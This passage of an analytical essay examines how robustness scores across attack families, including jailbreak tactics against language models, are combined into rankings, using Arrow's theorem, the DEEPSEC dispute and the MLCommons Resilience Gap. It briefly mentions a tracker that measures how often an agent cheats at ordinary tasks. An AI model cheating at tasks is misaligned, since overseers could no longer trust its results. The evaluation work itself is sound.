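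Frederic Lord attacked the rule in 1953 with a story retold in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading* (Velleman and Wilkinson, 1993). A professor who sells football numbers is accused of giving first-year students unusually low ones. A statistician tests the accusation by calculating means and standard deviations. The professor protests that the numbers are only labels, but the calculation answers the question because the complaint was about the size of the numbers.

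Velleman and Wilkinson conclude that scale type depends on the question as well as on the data. They describe a raffle with tickets numbered in order of arrival. One woman used the winning number, 126, as a label when she checked her ticket, and as a count when she remarked that the room didn't seem to hold 126 people. They add that percentages fit none of Stevens's types, because they have fixed limits at both ends. This applies to robust accuracy, which is a percentage.

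These objections justify using the average for some questions. If someone asks what share of the 300 tests a model passed, the average gives that share, and theorems about ordinal scales are irrelevant. Asking which model is most resistant differs from Lord's question because it concerns something beyond the numbers in the table. Lord's statistician had only one set of football numbers and never had to compare them with another kind of number. An evaluator who averages over families does have to compare different kinds of number, and changing the question does not provide the missing exchange rate between them.

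Louis Guttman's version of the objection is more helpful to the evaluator. He argued that researchers should state a loss function, a measure of how bad each possible error would be, instead of asking which calculations are permitted. The losses then give the numbers their meaning. Researchers in information retrieval, the study of search engines, are having a similar argument about reciprocal rank. This score is 1 if the first useful result is at the top of the list, 1/2 if it is second and 1/3 if it is third. *Categorical, Ratio, and Professorial Data* (2023) recounts that the organisers of a 2023 conference circulated guidance that averaging requires an interval scale and that reciprocal rank is hard to interpret as one. Those who disagree start from a model of what users do with a list of results and derive the scores from it, so the averages have a clear interpretation if the model is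 right.

An evaluator of robustness can do the same by stating how much harm a failure under each family would cause. Counting all failures equally treats them as equally harmful, which may be a poor assumption. Roberts describes an air pollution index from the early 1970s that added up the weights of all emitted pollutants. Weight is a common unit, so the index was meaningful in the technical sense, and carbon monoxide made up more than half of the total. But carbon monoxide does far less harm than the same weight of nitrogen oxides. When researchers adjusted for the level at which each pollutant becomes harmful, carbon monoxide's share fell to about 2%. Adding failures under F1 to failures under F2 has the same weakness if one kind of failure is much more harmful than the other.

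John Tukey objected that scale types are too rigid, because real measurements are nearly always approximate. Treating a scale with almost equal intervals as purely ordinal throws away good information. For robustness, this means the exchange rate between attack families need not be exact, provided that no plausible error in it would change the ranking. Velleman and Wilkinson likewise recommend checking, after the analysis has produced a conclusion, that the scale it requires is reasonable for the data.

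In the running example, A stays ahead of B on average as long as a point on F2 is worth less than about 1.43 points on F1 or F3. In the simple case with independent tries, A also keeps the best average if the evaluator cuts F1 from 20 tries to 8, but loses it to C at 7. A smaller change reverses the worst-family ranking of B and C. Raising F3 from 20 tries to 23 lowers B's score on that family from 45 to 39.9, just below C's worst score of 40. So an evaluator who knows the relative strength of the attacks only to within a factor of two could defend the claim that A has a better average than C, but not that B has a better worst-family score than C.

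## Arrow's theorem with attack families as voters

If an evaluator can't say how a point on one attack family compares with a point on another, they could ignore the size of the scores and use only their order. They then have one ranking of the models for each family and must combine these into an overall ranking. This is the same problem as an election in which the attack families are the voters and the models are the candidates. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no rule for combining rankings satisfies all of a short list of reasonable-looking conditions.

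### A majority cycle

In the running example, the three families rank the models as follows:

| | F1 | F2 | F3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | A (90) | B (55) | C (75) |
| Middle | B (65) | C (40) | A (70) |
| Worst | C (40) | A (20) | B (45) |

The simplest rule is majority rule, under which one model beats another if it scores higher on more families. A beats B on F1 and F3, B beats C on F1 and F2, and C beats A on F2 and F3. These results form a cycle, so no model is best under this rule. A buyer who always switched to a model that won on most families would go from A to C, then to B, and then back to A. Condorcet described such cycles in 1785.

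Averaging each model's ranks avoids cycles, but here all three models tie because each comes first once, second once and third once.

### Arrow's conditions

For attack families, Arrow's conditions are:

- **Unrestricted domain:** whatever rankings the families give, the rule produces an overall ranking of all the models, possibly with ties but without cycles.
- **Weak Pareto:** a model that does better than another on every family ranks above it overall.
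- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives:** the overall order of two models depends only on how each family orders those two.
- **Non-dictatorship:** no family is so powerful that a model ahead on that family always ranks higher overall.

No rule meets all four conditions if there are at least three models and at least two families. Majority rule fails unrestricted domain because it produces a cycle from the table above. With only two models, majority rule meets all four, so a buyer choosing between two finalists doesn't face the problem.

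Morreau (2013), in *Mr. Fit, Mr. Simplicity and Mr. Scope*, gives a short proof of a closely related theorem, and the running example can illustrate it. Morreau assumes that the rule ignores the models' names, so the same pattern of wins and losses always leads to the same verdict. This assumption shortens the proof, though Arrow's theorem doesn't need it.

Take two models X and Y, with Y ahead on every family. By weak Pareto, Y ranks higher. Now let X overtake Y on F1, then on F3 and finally on F2. At the end X is ahead everywhere and must rank higher, so Y loses its lead at one of these steps. Suppose this happens when X overtakes it on F3, as it would under majority rule. Then

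- a model that is ahead on F1 only ranks below its rival
- a model that is ahead on F1 and F3 ranks at least level with its rival

In the table, A is ahead of C on F1 only, so C ranks above A. A is ahead of B on F1 and F3, so A ranks at least level with B. If there are no cycles, C must rank above B.

This argument didn't use the order of B and C on F1 or F2, because A is above both on F1 and below both on F2. So C would rank above B whenever it was ahead on F3, whatever their order on F1 and F2. By independence, this holds even if A is not in the table or has different scores. Since model names don't matter either, F3 decides the order of every pair of models it separates, which makes it a dictator. If Y had lost its lead at the F1 or F2 step, a similar argument would have made that family the dictator. Majority rule avoids a dictator by ranking B above C, but this creates the cycle.

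### How an added model changes the order

Rules that break the independence condition are common in practice. Suppose an evaluator divides each score by the best score on that family and averages the results. B leads A narrowly. The evaluator then adds a model D, which scores 10 on F1, 100 on F2 and 10 on F3:

| Model | Average share of the best score | The same, after adding D |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.766 | 0.711 |
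| B | 0.774 | 0.624 |
| C | 0.724 | 0.615 |
| D | | 0.415 |

A now leads B, although neither model's scores have changed and D comes last. Before D arrived, B had the best score on F2, so its share there was 1. D scores 100 on F2, which lowers B's share to 0.55 but A's only from 0.36 to 0.20. Arrow's theorem doesn't cover this rule, because the rule uses the size of the scores, but it still has the defect that the independence condition is meant to exclude. The plain average and the worst-family score don't have this defect, since each model's result is calculated only from its own scores.

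Rules based only on ranks can have the same defect. HELM, a large suite of tests for language models, ranks them by mean win rate, which is how often a model scores higher than a randomly chosen rival on a randomly chosen test. In the running example, all three models have a win rate of 50%. Suppose B's developer also submits model E, a slightly weaker copy of B that scores 64, 54 and 44. B's win rate then rises to 67%, which puts it first, while A's rises to 56% and C's falls to 44%.

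### Diversity and stability

In *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, Zhang and Hardt (2024) study how sensitive real benchmarks are to changes of this kind, treating the tasks in a benchmark as voters. Their measure of diversity is 0 if all tasks rank the models identically and 1 if, as in the running example, the rankings agree no more than random ones would.

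Sensitivity was measured by searching for changes that move the models as far as possible in the overall ranking without altering their order on any task. For benchmarks that combine ranks, the change was adding other models. For benchmarks that average scores, it was giving random labels to some of a task's test items, which shrinks the gaps between models on that task. Adding random labels resembles weakening one attack family while leaving the others unchanged.

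Across seven benchmarks that average scores and eleven that combine ranks, the more diverse ones were more sensitive. A benchmark made of one task copied many times would be perfectly stable but no more informative than the single task. None of the real benchmarks offered a better trade-off between diversity and stability than a straight line between this extreme and a benchmark of random rankings.

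Zhang and Hardt searched for the most disruptive changes, so ordinary additions to a leaderboard probably move the ranking less than in their results. The trade-off is still awkward for robustness, because evaluators include different attack families to expose different weaknesses, and an overall ranking depends most on arbitrary choices when the families differ in this way.

### How often cycles occur

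Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, looked for cycles and flips in HELM's results on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects. Their voters are metrics such as accuracy, response time and length of output, not attacks. On formal logic, the metrics gave these rankings:

| | Accuracy | Time | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | GPT-4 | Qwen1.5 | GPT-3.5 |
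| Middle | Qwen1.5 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
| Worst | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Qwen1.5 |

This is the same pattern as the running example, so majority rule produces a cycle. Gordienko and colleagues found cycles in 51 of the 57 subjects. They also ranked the 15 most accurate models in each subject by average rank and then added one more model. In 44 subjects, this reversed the order of at least two of the original 15. In world history, adding Llama-2 moved Claude 3 Opus from third to fifth, behind Qwen1.5 and GPT-3.5.

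The figure of 51 out of 57 makes cycles look more common than they are. A subject counted if any three of six metrics produced a cycle among any three models, which with 22 models gives each subject up to about 30,000 chances. In a separate test, Gordienko and colleagues fixed the models and metrics in advance, and majority rule gave a ranking without cycles in 93.65% of nearly 200,000 cases, compared with 66.64% for random rankings. But that result may overstate how often majority rule avoids cycles, because four of the six metrics in this test were slightly different ways of scoring accuracy. When the voters were one accuracy metric plus time and length, the share fell to 80.84%.

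Cycles also become more likely as the number of models grows. With three metrics, majority rule gave a proper ranking in 98% of cases for sets of three models, but in only 80% for sets of nine.

### When majority rule works

Majority rule has no cycles if the rankings have enough structure. Gordienko and colleagues test for three kinds of structure. The best known is single-peakedness, which the economist Duncan Black studied in 1948. Rankings are single-peaked if one can arrange the models along a line so that each voter ranks models lower the further they are from its top choice in either direction. With an odd number of voters, majority rule then always gives a proper ranking.

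For three models, this means that the one in the middle of the line never comes last. On questions about human aging, GPT-4-0613 came first or second on accuracy, time and length, so it can take the middle position, and it won by majority. In the running example, no model can take the middle position, because C comes last on F1, A on F2 and B on F3.

The attack families' rankings of models might be single-peaked if the families were all the same kind of pixel change at different strengths and the models differed mainly in the strength they had been trained to resist. Models trained to resist weak attacks might then do best against weak attacks, and those trained to resist strong attacks might do best against strong ones. It is harder to think of a similar ordering of models for families as different as rotations and pixel changes.

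The other two conditions require broader agreement:

- **Group separability:** within any set of three or more models, one can split off a group that every voter places entirely above or entirely below the rest. Majority rule then works if the number of voters is odd.
- **Distance restriction:** any two voters disagree about the order of at most one pair of models. Nearly identical attacks might satisfy this.

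All three conditions are sufficient but not necessary for majority rule to give a proper ranking. In the test closest to the robustness setting, Gordienko and colleagues ranked six simple classifiers on 63 datasets by accuracy, robustness to changes in the inputs and robustness to changes in the labels. Only 17 datasets met any of the conditions, but majority rule gave a proper ranking on 51, and on 60 one model beat every other by majority. The voters in this test are metrics, so the rates don't carry over directly to attack families, but they suggest that an evaluator should check the results for a cycle before treating cycles as a problem.

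If there is a cycle and no model beats all the others, Gordienko and colleagues recommend reporting a shortlist, the smallest group of models that each beat every model outside the group. In the running example, the shortlist is A, B and C.

### Do the conditions apply to criteria?

It isn't obvious that an evaluator combining results across attack families should accept conditions designed for elections. Philosophers have debated a similar question about how scientists choose between theories. Thomas Kuhn argued that scientists use criteria such as accuracy, simplicity and scope, and can rationally weight them differently. Okasha (2011), in *Theory Choice and Social Choice*, treats each criterion as a voter and finds Arrow's conditions just as reasonable for theories as for elections. If that is right, Arrow's theorem implies that there are no acceptable procedures for choosing a theory,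 whereas Kuhn believed there were too many.

Weak Pareto is hard to reject, since it only requires that a model that beats another on every attack family also ranks above it overall. Independence prevents a weaker copy of B from changing how B ranks against another model. Non-dictatorship is easier to give up. A regulator who cares about one family far more than the rest could rank models by that family and use the others to break ties, which satisfies the remaining conditions.

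Okasha considers a rule like this for theories, with fit to the data as the dictator, and objects that data contain noise. The same objection applies to robustness. If F1 were the dictator, a model that resisted one more input in 100 under F1 would rank higher even if it did much worse under every other family, and a difference of one input may be luck.

Most of the debate concerns unrestricted domain. Morreau argues that this condition makes no sense for criteria that can rank a given set of theories in only one way. If one theory is simpler than another, no experiment could have made it less simple. He illustrates this with an invented science that has seven theories and two criteria, simplicity and fit to the data. There are 47,293 ways to rank seven theories if ties are allowed, so two criteria could in principle produce more than two billion combinations of rankings. In his example at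 most 511 of these can occur, so a rule for choosing theories only has to work for those.

Okasha (2015), in *On Arrow's Theorem and Scientific Rationality*, accepts that some criteria are fixed in this way. But he points out that Arrow's other conditions can conflict even when far fewer combinations are possible, so Morreau's point doesn't show that the impossibility is avoided. The economist John Weymark partly settled the case of two criteria where one is fixed, the other can rank the theories in any order, and neither has ties. Rules that satisfy the other conditions exist, but a single criterion alone decides the order of at least one pair among any three theories.

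### Ranking models that don't exist yet

An evaluator who wants to rank only A, B and C is in the position Morreau describes. The scores are known, and it doesn't matter what the rule would do with a different table. But someone who writes a standard or runs a leaderboard chooses the rule before seeing most of the models. *Theory choice with ordinal grading* (Boyer-Kassem, 2026) defends unrestricted domain on similar practical grounds. It argues that even if each criterion can rank a particular set of theories in only one way, people want to use the same rule for other theories and other criteria.

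Morreau also shows how the impossibility can return. His theorem requires every pattern of rankings to occur among some three models, but they can be different models for each pattern. Under that condition, a rule that ignores the models' names and satisfies weak Pareto must have a dictator. A public leaderboard should ignore names, because otherwise a vendor's identity could affect its position.

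With no ties, three attack families can rank three models in 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 ways, or 36 patterns if it doesn't matter which model is which. A leaderboard with 186 classifiers, like the one that *VanillaBench* examined, contains more than a million sets of three models, so a fixed set of three families could produce all 36 patterns if the families disagree often enough.

The definitions of the families allow any combination of model rankings, even when one family contains another. A model can't do better against pixel changes of up to 8/255 than against changes of up to 4/255, because the larger limit includes everything the smaller one allows. But this restricts each model's scores, not how the models rank against each other. One model could score 90 under the smaller limit and 10 under the larger, while another scored 50 and 40, which would reverse their order.

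Whether developers will build models that show every pattern is an empirical question. Varied patterns are likely because developers can train against some families and neglect others. If the families are nearly identical attacks, many patterns may never occur, but then the evaluator would have learned almost as much from a single family. When the families differ substantially and new models keep appearing, it seems safest to assume that Arrow's problem applies.

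Another difficulty, raised by Stegenga (2015) in *Theory Choice and Social Choice*, is deciding what counts as a voter. Elections have a principled way to settle this, but philosophers disagree about which criteria count in choosing a theory and how finely to divide them. Simplicity might be one criterion or several. Evaluators can also choose which attack families to count and how finely to divide them. If an evaluator splits F1 into three families that all rank the models A, B, C, then A beats B by four families to one, B beats C by four to one, and A beats C by three to two. The cycle disappears and A wins. Splitting F2 in the same way makes B win, and splitting F3 makes C win. Stegenga adds that Arrow's problem remains on any reasonable list of voters.

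### Using more information than ranks

The economist Amartya Sen responded to Arrow by questioning the rule's inputs. Rankings omit the size of differences and don't allow comparisons between voters. Sen let the rule use numerical scores and asked which comparisons of those scores are meaningful. An evaluator who knows more than the order of the models can satisfy all of Arrow's conditions, as long as independence now means that the order of two models depends only on their scores.

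Measurement theory makes this precise by specifying which changes of scale are permitted. If each family has its own ordinal scale, only ranks are meaningful and the impossibility remains. As Okasha explains, it also remains if the evaluator knows the relative size of differences within each family but cannot compare anything across families. Avoiding the impossibility requires some comparison across families. The economists Claude d'Aspremont and Louis Gevers, and later Kevin Roberts, worked out which rules each kind of comparison allows, and Kai-yuen Tsui and John Weymark did the same for scales with separate units.

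| What the evaluator can compare across families | Rules that become available | Ranking in the running example |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | None that meets all of Arrow's conditions | None |
| Levels | Worst-family score (maximin), leximin | B, C, A |
| Differences | Sum, average | A, B, C |
| Percentage changes, if no score is negative | Product, geometric mean | B, A, C |
| Levels and differences | Maximin, leximin, sum, average | Depends on the rule |

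Maximin ranks models by their worst-family scores. Leximin does the same but breaks ties by comparing the second-worst scores, then the third-worst, and so on. Suppose model G scores 90, 90 and 45 on three attack families, and model B scores 65, 55 and 45. G dominates B, but maximin ranks them equal because both have a worst score of 45. Leximin then compares their second-worst scores, 90 and 55, and ranks G higher.

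Stegenga claims that criteria must share a scale before anyone can compare them. Okasha replies that separate ratio scales are enough, because percentage changes don't depend on the units. An evaluator can still say that a new model gained 20% on one attack family and lost 10% on another, and comparing models by the product of their scores uses only this information. No score can be negative, but this is easy to ensure if each score is the size of the smallest change that defeats the model.

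Evaluators may not have the information that Sen's approach needs. Stegenga argues that scientists usually don't, because criteria such as fruitfulness allow only rankings. Okasha largely agrees that the approach works in some cases and fails in others. He says it works for Bayesian reasoning, because Bayesian reasoning multiplies a theory's prior probability by the probability of the evidence if the theory is true. Arguments from probability theory support combining them this way.

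Attack families lie somewhere in between. Robust accuracies are formally comparable because they are counts, but Okasha warns that a formally meaningful comparison can still serve no purpose. The evaluator needs something like Guttman's loss function to give the comparison a purpose.

Even when all the comparisons are legitimate, the evaluator still has to choose a rule, because the average favours A while maximin and the geometric mean favour B. Okasha makes the same point about choosing between theories. He argues that escaping Arrow's problem leads back to Kuhn's, where many procedures are acceptable and the formal conditions don't single one out.

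Boyer-Kassem proposes a less demanding kind of comparison, in which scientists grade each theory on every criterion using the same scale, from Poor to Excellent. This permits comparisons of levels but not of differences. He recommends Majority Judgment, which ranks theories by their median grade. If the medians are equal, the ranking depends on the grades on either side. When one theory has both the higher and the lower of these, the theory whose grades are closer together ranks higher.

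Suppose an evaluator grades robust accuracy as Poor below 30, Fair from 30, Good from 50 and Very Good from 70. A gets Very Good, Poor and Very Good on the three families, B gets Good, Good and Fair, and C gets Fair, Fair and Very Good. A wins with a median of Very Good. But if the evaluator considers F3 an easy test and requires 75 for a Very Good on it, A's grade on F3 drops to Good. A and B then tie with a median of Good, and B wins because its other two grades are closer together. With grades, the evaluator doesn't have to decide how much each point in one family is worth in another, but the cut-offs still have to represent the same level of resistance in each family.

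## When an average over families is informative

An average over attack families is informative only if a point on one family is worth as much as a point on another. This holds when each score is the chance of surviving an attack the model may face, because a point then means one more survival per hundred attacks, whichever family they come from. The average is then a forecast of how often the model will survive, and its accuracy depends on whether the weights match how often each family occurs.

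### The average as an expectation

Suppose an attacker picks a test input at random and then, without looking at it, draws an attack family at random. Family i comes up with probability wᵢ, and these probabilities add up to 1. If sᵢ is the model's score on family i, written as a fraction, then

- probability of survival = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ

This is the weighted average score. With equal weights it is the plain average, so model A's score of 60 means that A would withstand 60% of attacks by someone who chose between F1, F2 and F3 at random with equal probability. The figure is the same for a group of attackers who each favour one family, if the three families are equally popular.

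A buyer may not need to know the exact weights. A is 25 points ahead of B on each of F1 and F3 and 35 points behind on F2. If F2 makes up a share w of the attacks, A's lead is 25(1 − w) − 35w, or 25 − 60w, so A is the better choice if F2 makes up less than about 42% of attacks.

Errors in the weights matter more for a model whose scores are far apart across families. If the evaluator assumes that 10% of all attacks are F1 when they are really F2, A's true survival rate is 7 points lower than the forecast, B's is 1 point lower, and C's is unchanged.

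The forecast also assumes that the attacker draws only one family per input. If the attacker instead tries two different families on each input, chosen at random, B's survival rate falls from 55% to 26.7%, based on the earlier breakdown of its failures. C's falls only from 51.7% to 40%, because the families break C on mostly the same inputs. C therefore overtakes B, which no weighting of the family scores would reveal.

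### The DEEPSEC dispute

In 2019, researchers argued in public over an average of this kind. Ling and colleagues had built DEEPSEC, a platform that tested many published defences for image classifiers against many published attacks and summarised each defence by its average result over all the attacks.

The attacks measured the size of a change in three ways: the largest change to any one pixel, the number of pixels changed, and the overall (Euclidean) length of the change. According to Carlini (2019), in *A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform for Security Analysis*, a robustness of 60% would mean that an attacker who chooses an attack in two random steps fails 60% of the time. The attacker first picks a distance measure, choosing largest change 50% of the time, number of pixels 5% and length 45%, and then picks one of the platform's attacks that use that measure. Carlini pointed out that no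 attacker would do this. The percentages probably reflect how many of the platform's attacks used each measure.

For the CIFAR-10 photographs, DEEPSEC printed naive adversarial training (NAT) in bold because it had the highest average. NAT is a simple defence that trains on adversarial examples. Other researchers had already attacked it directly. According to Carlini, NAT was less accurate in those tests, under every distance measure, than a method by Madry and colleagues that trains on examples from a stronger attack.

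The DEEPSEC team replied in the GitHub thread that began with Carlini's *Paper uses averages instead of the minimum for security analysis* (2019). They agreed that security is a worst-case guarantee, but said that in practice it is often "relative or statistical". They gave the example of Windows 10, which people consider more secure than Windows XP although neither is safe from every attack. They added that the Madry model is more secure only against changes within a strict size limit. Carlini answered that one can compare imperfect defences without averaging over attacks. Against pixel changes of up to 0.031 of the range, or about 8/255, the Madry model kept roughly 45% accuracy and another defence, PixelDefend, kept 9%.

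The Windows comparison is a reasonable argument for some averages. Much malware goes out to millions of machines at once, and security companies can count how often each kind turns up. DEEPSEC had no such counts for attacks on image classifiers, so the choice of attacks to include determined its weights. The point about the size limit is also fair, but it is a reason to report results for larger changes separately.

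### Separating the average from DEEPSEC's other faults

Averaging over distance measures can't by itself explain why NAT came first. If NAT does worse under all three measures in direct tests, it also does worse on every weighted average of those three results.

Averaging over weak and strong attacks in one measure could explain it. Suppose NAT classifies 90% of inputs correctly under each of five weak attacks and none under a strong one, while the Madry model classifies 80% correctly under each weak attack and 45% under the strong one. NAT then has the higher average, 75% against 74.2%, although an attacker using the strong attack would defeat it every time.

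But the scores that went into DEEPSEC's averages were also unreliable, for reasons unrelated to averaging. Carlini lists these among others:

| Fault | Detail |
|---|---|
| Replayed attacks | DEEPSEC made its adversarial images on an undefended model and then showed them to the defended ones |
| Weak attacks | FGSM, a simple one-step attack, succeeded 30.4% of the time on handwritten digits; Carlini's version reached 66% on the same model |
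| Weakened defence | DEEPSEC trained its version of the Madry method for 20 passes over the data instead of 83, and on a smaller model |
| Unequal samples | One attack's 39% success rate came from 134 images, and another's 16.3% came from 1,000 |
| No error bars | Over 16 runs, the success rate of DEEPSEC's FGSM had a standard deviation of 6.8 points |

Reporting the minimum instead of the average would not have fixed any of these problems. The weakened defence and the replayed attacks may have contributed more than the averaging to NAT's lead over the Madry method.

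On GitHub, the two sides also discussed the replayed attacks under Carlini's *Attacks are not run on defenses in an all-pairs manner* (2019). Carlini compared the test to running existing malware on a new computer that stores the bytes of a number in an unusual order. The malware would fail, but the computer would be no more secure. The authors replied that they had assumed an attacker who knows the model but not the defence. They also argued that attacks tailored to a defence depend on the attacker's skill, and that nobody can prove any such attack is the best. Carlini accepted that the results show how well attacks transfer from one model to another, and asked the authors to state that limit wherever they drew conclusions.

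### How the list of families sets the weights

Even with equal weights, the average depends on how the evaluator draws up the list of families. If someone adds a near-copy of F2 to the running example, such as the same attack with a different random start, and every model scores the same on it as on F2, then F2's score counts twice in the average.

| Model | F1 | F2 | Copy of F2 | F3 | Average without the copy | Average with the copy |
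|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 20 | 20 | 70 | 60 | 50 |
| B | 65 | 55 | 55 | 45 | 55 | 55 |
| C | 40 | 40 | 40 | 75 | 51.7 | 48.8 |

Adding the copy lowers A's average from 60 to 50 and leaves B's at 55, so B now leads. The models haven't changed, and the evaluator has learned nothing new about them. The copy has raised the weight on F2-type attacks from a third to a half, past the 42% at which B overtakes A. The worst-family scores are still 20, 45 and 40.

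The evaluator could average F2 with its copy first and then average over the three groups, which restores A's lead. This requires deciding which attacks are copies, which is hard when two attacks are similar but not identical. Weighting attacks by their observed frequencies avoids the problem. If F2 and its copy together make up a third of real attacks, their combined weight is a third whether they are counted as one family or two.

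Maple, Tapwal and colleagues (2026) warn in *A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks* that well-publicised styles dominate jailbreak test sets, while methods such as encoding a request may be underrepresented. Developers may then prepare for the familiar styles and get misleadingly good scores. Maple, Tapwal and colleagues propose classifying each prompt by how it manipulates the model, assigning it to exactly one category, and sampling evenly across categories. This would stop near-copies from accumulating unnoticed, but the weights would not match real attacks, because a category that attackers rarely use would count as much as one they use every day.

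The same issue arises when an index combines whole benchmarks. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces a safety index made from four public evaluations and one adversarial test of whether refusals hold under common jailbreak techniques. The index is meant to reflect both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. If the five parts had equal weight, a model that lost 30 points on the adversarial test would lose only 6 points overall, and could regain them by improving on the other four. A buyer worried about jailbreaks would do better to look at the adversarial test separately.

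### Evidence that would justify the weights

Averages are on firmest ground when nobody is choosing the inputs to cause failure. Fog does not pick the camera that handles it worst. Suppose F1 is glare, F2 is fog and F3 is rain, and the models read road signs from a camera. Two towns have recorded how their bad-weather images divide between the three conditions:

| | Glare | Fog | Rain | A | B | C |
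|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inland town | 30% | 10% | 60% | 71 | 52 | 61 |
| Foggy port | 10% | 50% | 40% | 47 | 52 | 54 |

The inland town should expect the fewest errors from A, and the port should expect the fewest from C. These weights should be based on a record of conditions where the cameras will operate, covering all seasons and showing how severe the conditions were. A test with light fog gives the wrong score for a place with thick fog, even if the share of foggy images is right.

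Even a correct average doesn't show whether errors cluster, which can matter to the town. Fog lasts for hours and affects every camera in the area, so A's errors would cluster, with 80 wrong readings in every 100 foggy images. The average is enough for someone who pays for each misread sign, but someone who must keep a road open every day also needs the score for fog.

Indiscriminate mass attacks are a similar case, because someone who sends the same jailbreak to hundreds of services has not chosen it for its effect on any one of them. An operator could weight each family by how often it appears in logs of attempted attacks. The logs need to include failed attempts, because a log of successes mostly shows what the current model is bad at. The operator also needs an independent check for attacks that its filters missed.

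*Guarding the Guardrails* (Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues, 2026) measured how common each type of jailbreak was in a red-teaming challenge and how often each succeeded. This is better evidence than a count of published methods, but people trying to win a challenge may behave differently from criminals or bored users. Frequencies also go out of date once attackers react to the defence, so an operator would have to keep measuring them.

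An evaluator who tracks one system over time can rely on weaker evidence about how common each family is. Suppose a new version of A scores 92, 30 and 66, which raises its average from 60 to 62.7. It is better on F1 and F2 and 4 points worse on F3. If F1 and F2 are equally common, the new version survives more attacks overall as long as F3 makes up less than 60% of them, so the evaluator only needs enough evidence to show that it does. If a new version improves on every family, the evaluator needs no evidence about how common they are.

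The tests must also stay the same. Maple and colleagues note that without a fixed structure, nobody can tell whether a score improved because the model became safer or because the attacks changed. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* runs its benchmarks on each new model release and keeps the test items private so that they stay out of training data. One of its figures, the share of runs in which an agent cheats at an ordinary task, is a mean over 25 scenarios. This mean can show whether cheating in those scenarios is becoming rarer, even if the scenarios don't occur equally often in real use.

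An average also has less sampling noise than a score on a single family. Suppose the 100 inputs in the running example are a random sample of those the model will receive. B's standard error, the typical size of the error from sampling, is about 5 points on each family but only 2.4 points for its average. Averaging helps C much less, reducing its standard error from 4.3 to 4.9 points on single families to 4.1, because its failures fall mostly on the same inputs. The lowest of several noisy scores also tends to be below the true lowest score. If a model's true score were 50 on each of three families, and the evaluator tested each family on a separate sample of 100 inputs, the lowest measured score would be about 46 on average.

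Averaging reduces noise, which is a good reason to average when the weights hardly matter, as with repeated runs of one attack. The mean of Carlini's 16 runs of DEEPSEC's FGSM has a standard error of 1.7 points, compared with 6.8 for a single run. Pooling several variants of an attack is also safe if each model scores about the same on all of them, which the evaluator can check before pooling. Low noise is no evidence that the weights are right, though, since an evaluator can estimate the wrong quantity precisely.

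### The MLCommons Resilience Gap

MLCommons, a non-profit industry association that develops benchmarks, published a draft jailbreak benchmark in October 2025. Goel, Parrish and colleagues (2025), in *AILuminate Security*, describe this version, v0.5. Its headline figure is

- Resilience Gap = share of safe replies without an attack − share of safe replies under attack

For text models, the evaluators start with 1,200 prompts covering twelve kinds of hazard, such as violent crime, privacy and hate. They send each prompt unaltered, and a judge model labels the reply as violating or non-violating. They then apply every jailbreak tactic to every prompt, and the same judge labels those replies. The score under attack is the share of those replies that are non-violating, so each tactic has equal weight. This score estimates how often a model would stay safe against someone who picked one of the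 tactics at random for each prompt.

Goel and colleagues tested 39 models with openly downloadable weights. On average, 79.89% of replies were safe without an attack and 60.07% under attack, a gap of 19.81 points before rounding. Every model scored lower under attack. MLCommons grades models from Poor to Excellent, mainly by comparing their rate of violating replies with a reference system's. Its official results page, *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5*, shows that 35 of the 39 models got a lower grade under attack; 29 dropped one grade and six dropped two.

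The number of lost grades is a rough measure, because the bands are wide. A model falls from Good to Fair at 23.1% violating replies and from Fair to Poor at 46.3%. It would therefore lose a grade by going from 23% to 24%, but not by going from 24% to 46%.

The gap between the two safe rates can also be small because a model was already unsafe before the attack and had little room to get worse. Among the hazards, sexual content had the smallest gap, 6.41 points, but also the lowest safe rate under attack, 52.87%. Hate had the largest gap, 25.71 points, and one of the higher safe rates under attack, 63.19%. A buyer who picked the model with the smallest gap could end up with one that was unsafe from the start. Goel and colleagues report both safe rates along with the gap, and the safe rate under attack is more useful to such a buyer.

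Equal weighting has a large effect here because the tactics differ so much. The two strongest greatly reduced safety overall, while the weakest, tactic 19, made almost no difference. Every tactic except the strongest raised the safe rate of at least one model, and in the pooled score these gains offset some of that model's losses under other tactics. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that including weak tactics dampens the effect of the strong ones.

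Suppose a model that isn't under attack gives safe replies to 80% of prompts, and it is tested against 19 tactics. If one tactic cuts this to 20% and the other 18 have no effect, the pooled score is 76.8% and the Resilience Gap is 3.2 points. An attacker who knew which tactic worked would get violating replies to 80% of prompts.

Goel and colleagues say the grades are not an assessment of risk, since an attacker needs to succeed only once. They also say the tactics tested should represent how people attack these systems in actual use. Equal weights are not based on such evidence. MLCommons withheld the names of the models and tactics, partly to avoid helping attackers. Outsiders therefore cannot reweight the scores using their own estimates of how often each tactic is used.

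The judge's errors add uncertainty. In a test on 921 labelled items altered with the attack techniques, the judge missed 17.1% of violating replies and wrongly flagged 29.7% of safe ones. But it flagged only 20.1% of the 39 models' replies when there was no attack. A judge that wrongly flagged 29.7% of safe replies would be expected to flag at least that share overall, so its false-positive rate must be lower without an attack than in the test.

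If the test's error rates hold under attack, the earlier correction for judge errors turns the measured 39.9% of violating replies into about 19%. Part of the Resilience Gap could therefore come from the judge producing more false positives on replies to jailbreaks. The 921 items may have been harder to judge than typical replies, so 19% is not a reliable estimate either. Goel and colleagues say the judge is less accurate than they would accept for a full release, but its signal is stable enough for grading.

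The v0.5 results are reasonable evidence that publicly known jailbreaks, each sent in a single English message, make many open models less safe. A developer could also rerun the benchmark after each change to a model and look for a drop. The results don't support a claim about how often real attackers would succeed, and a small gap does not show that a model resists the most effective tactic against it.

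MLCommons had planned a full version for early 2026. In February it instead published v0.7, the classification scheme by Maple and colleagues, which MLCommons (2026) describes as "not a Benchmark release", so there are no new model scores to compare with the 39. MLCommons recommends checking the judge's accuracy separately for each attack family, because overall figures can hide attack families where the judge is inaccurate.

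## The maximin rule and its rivals

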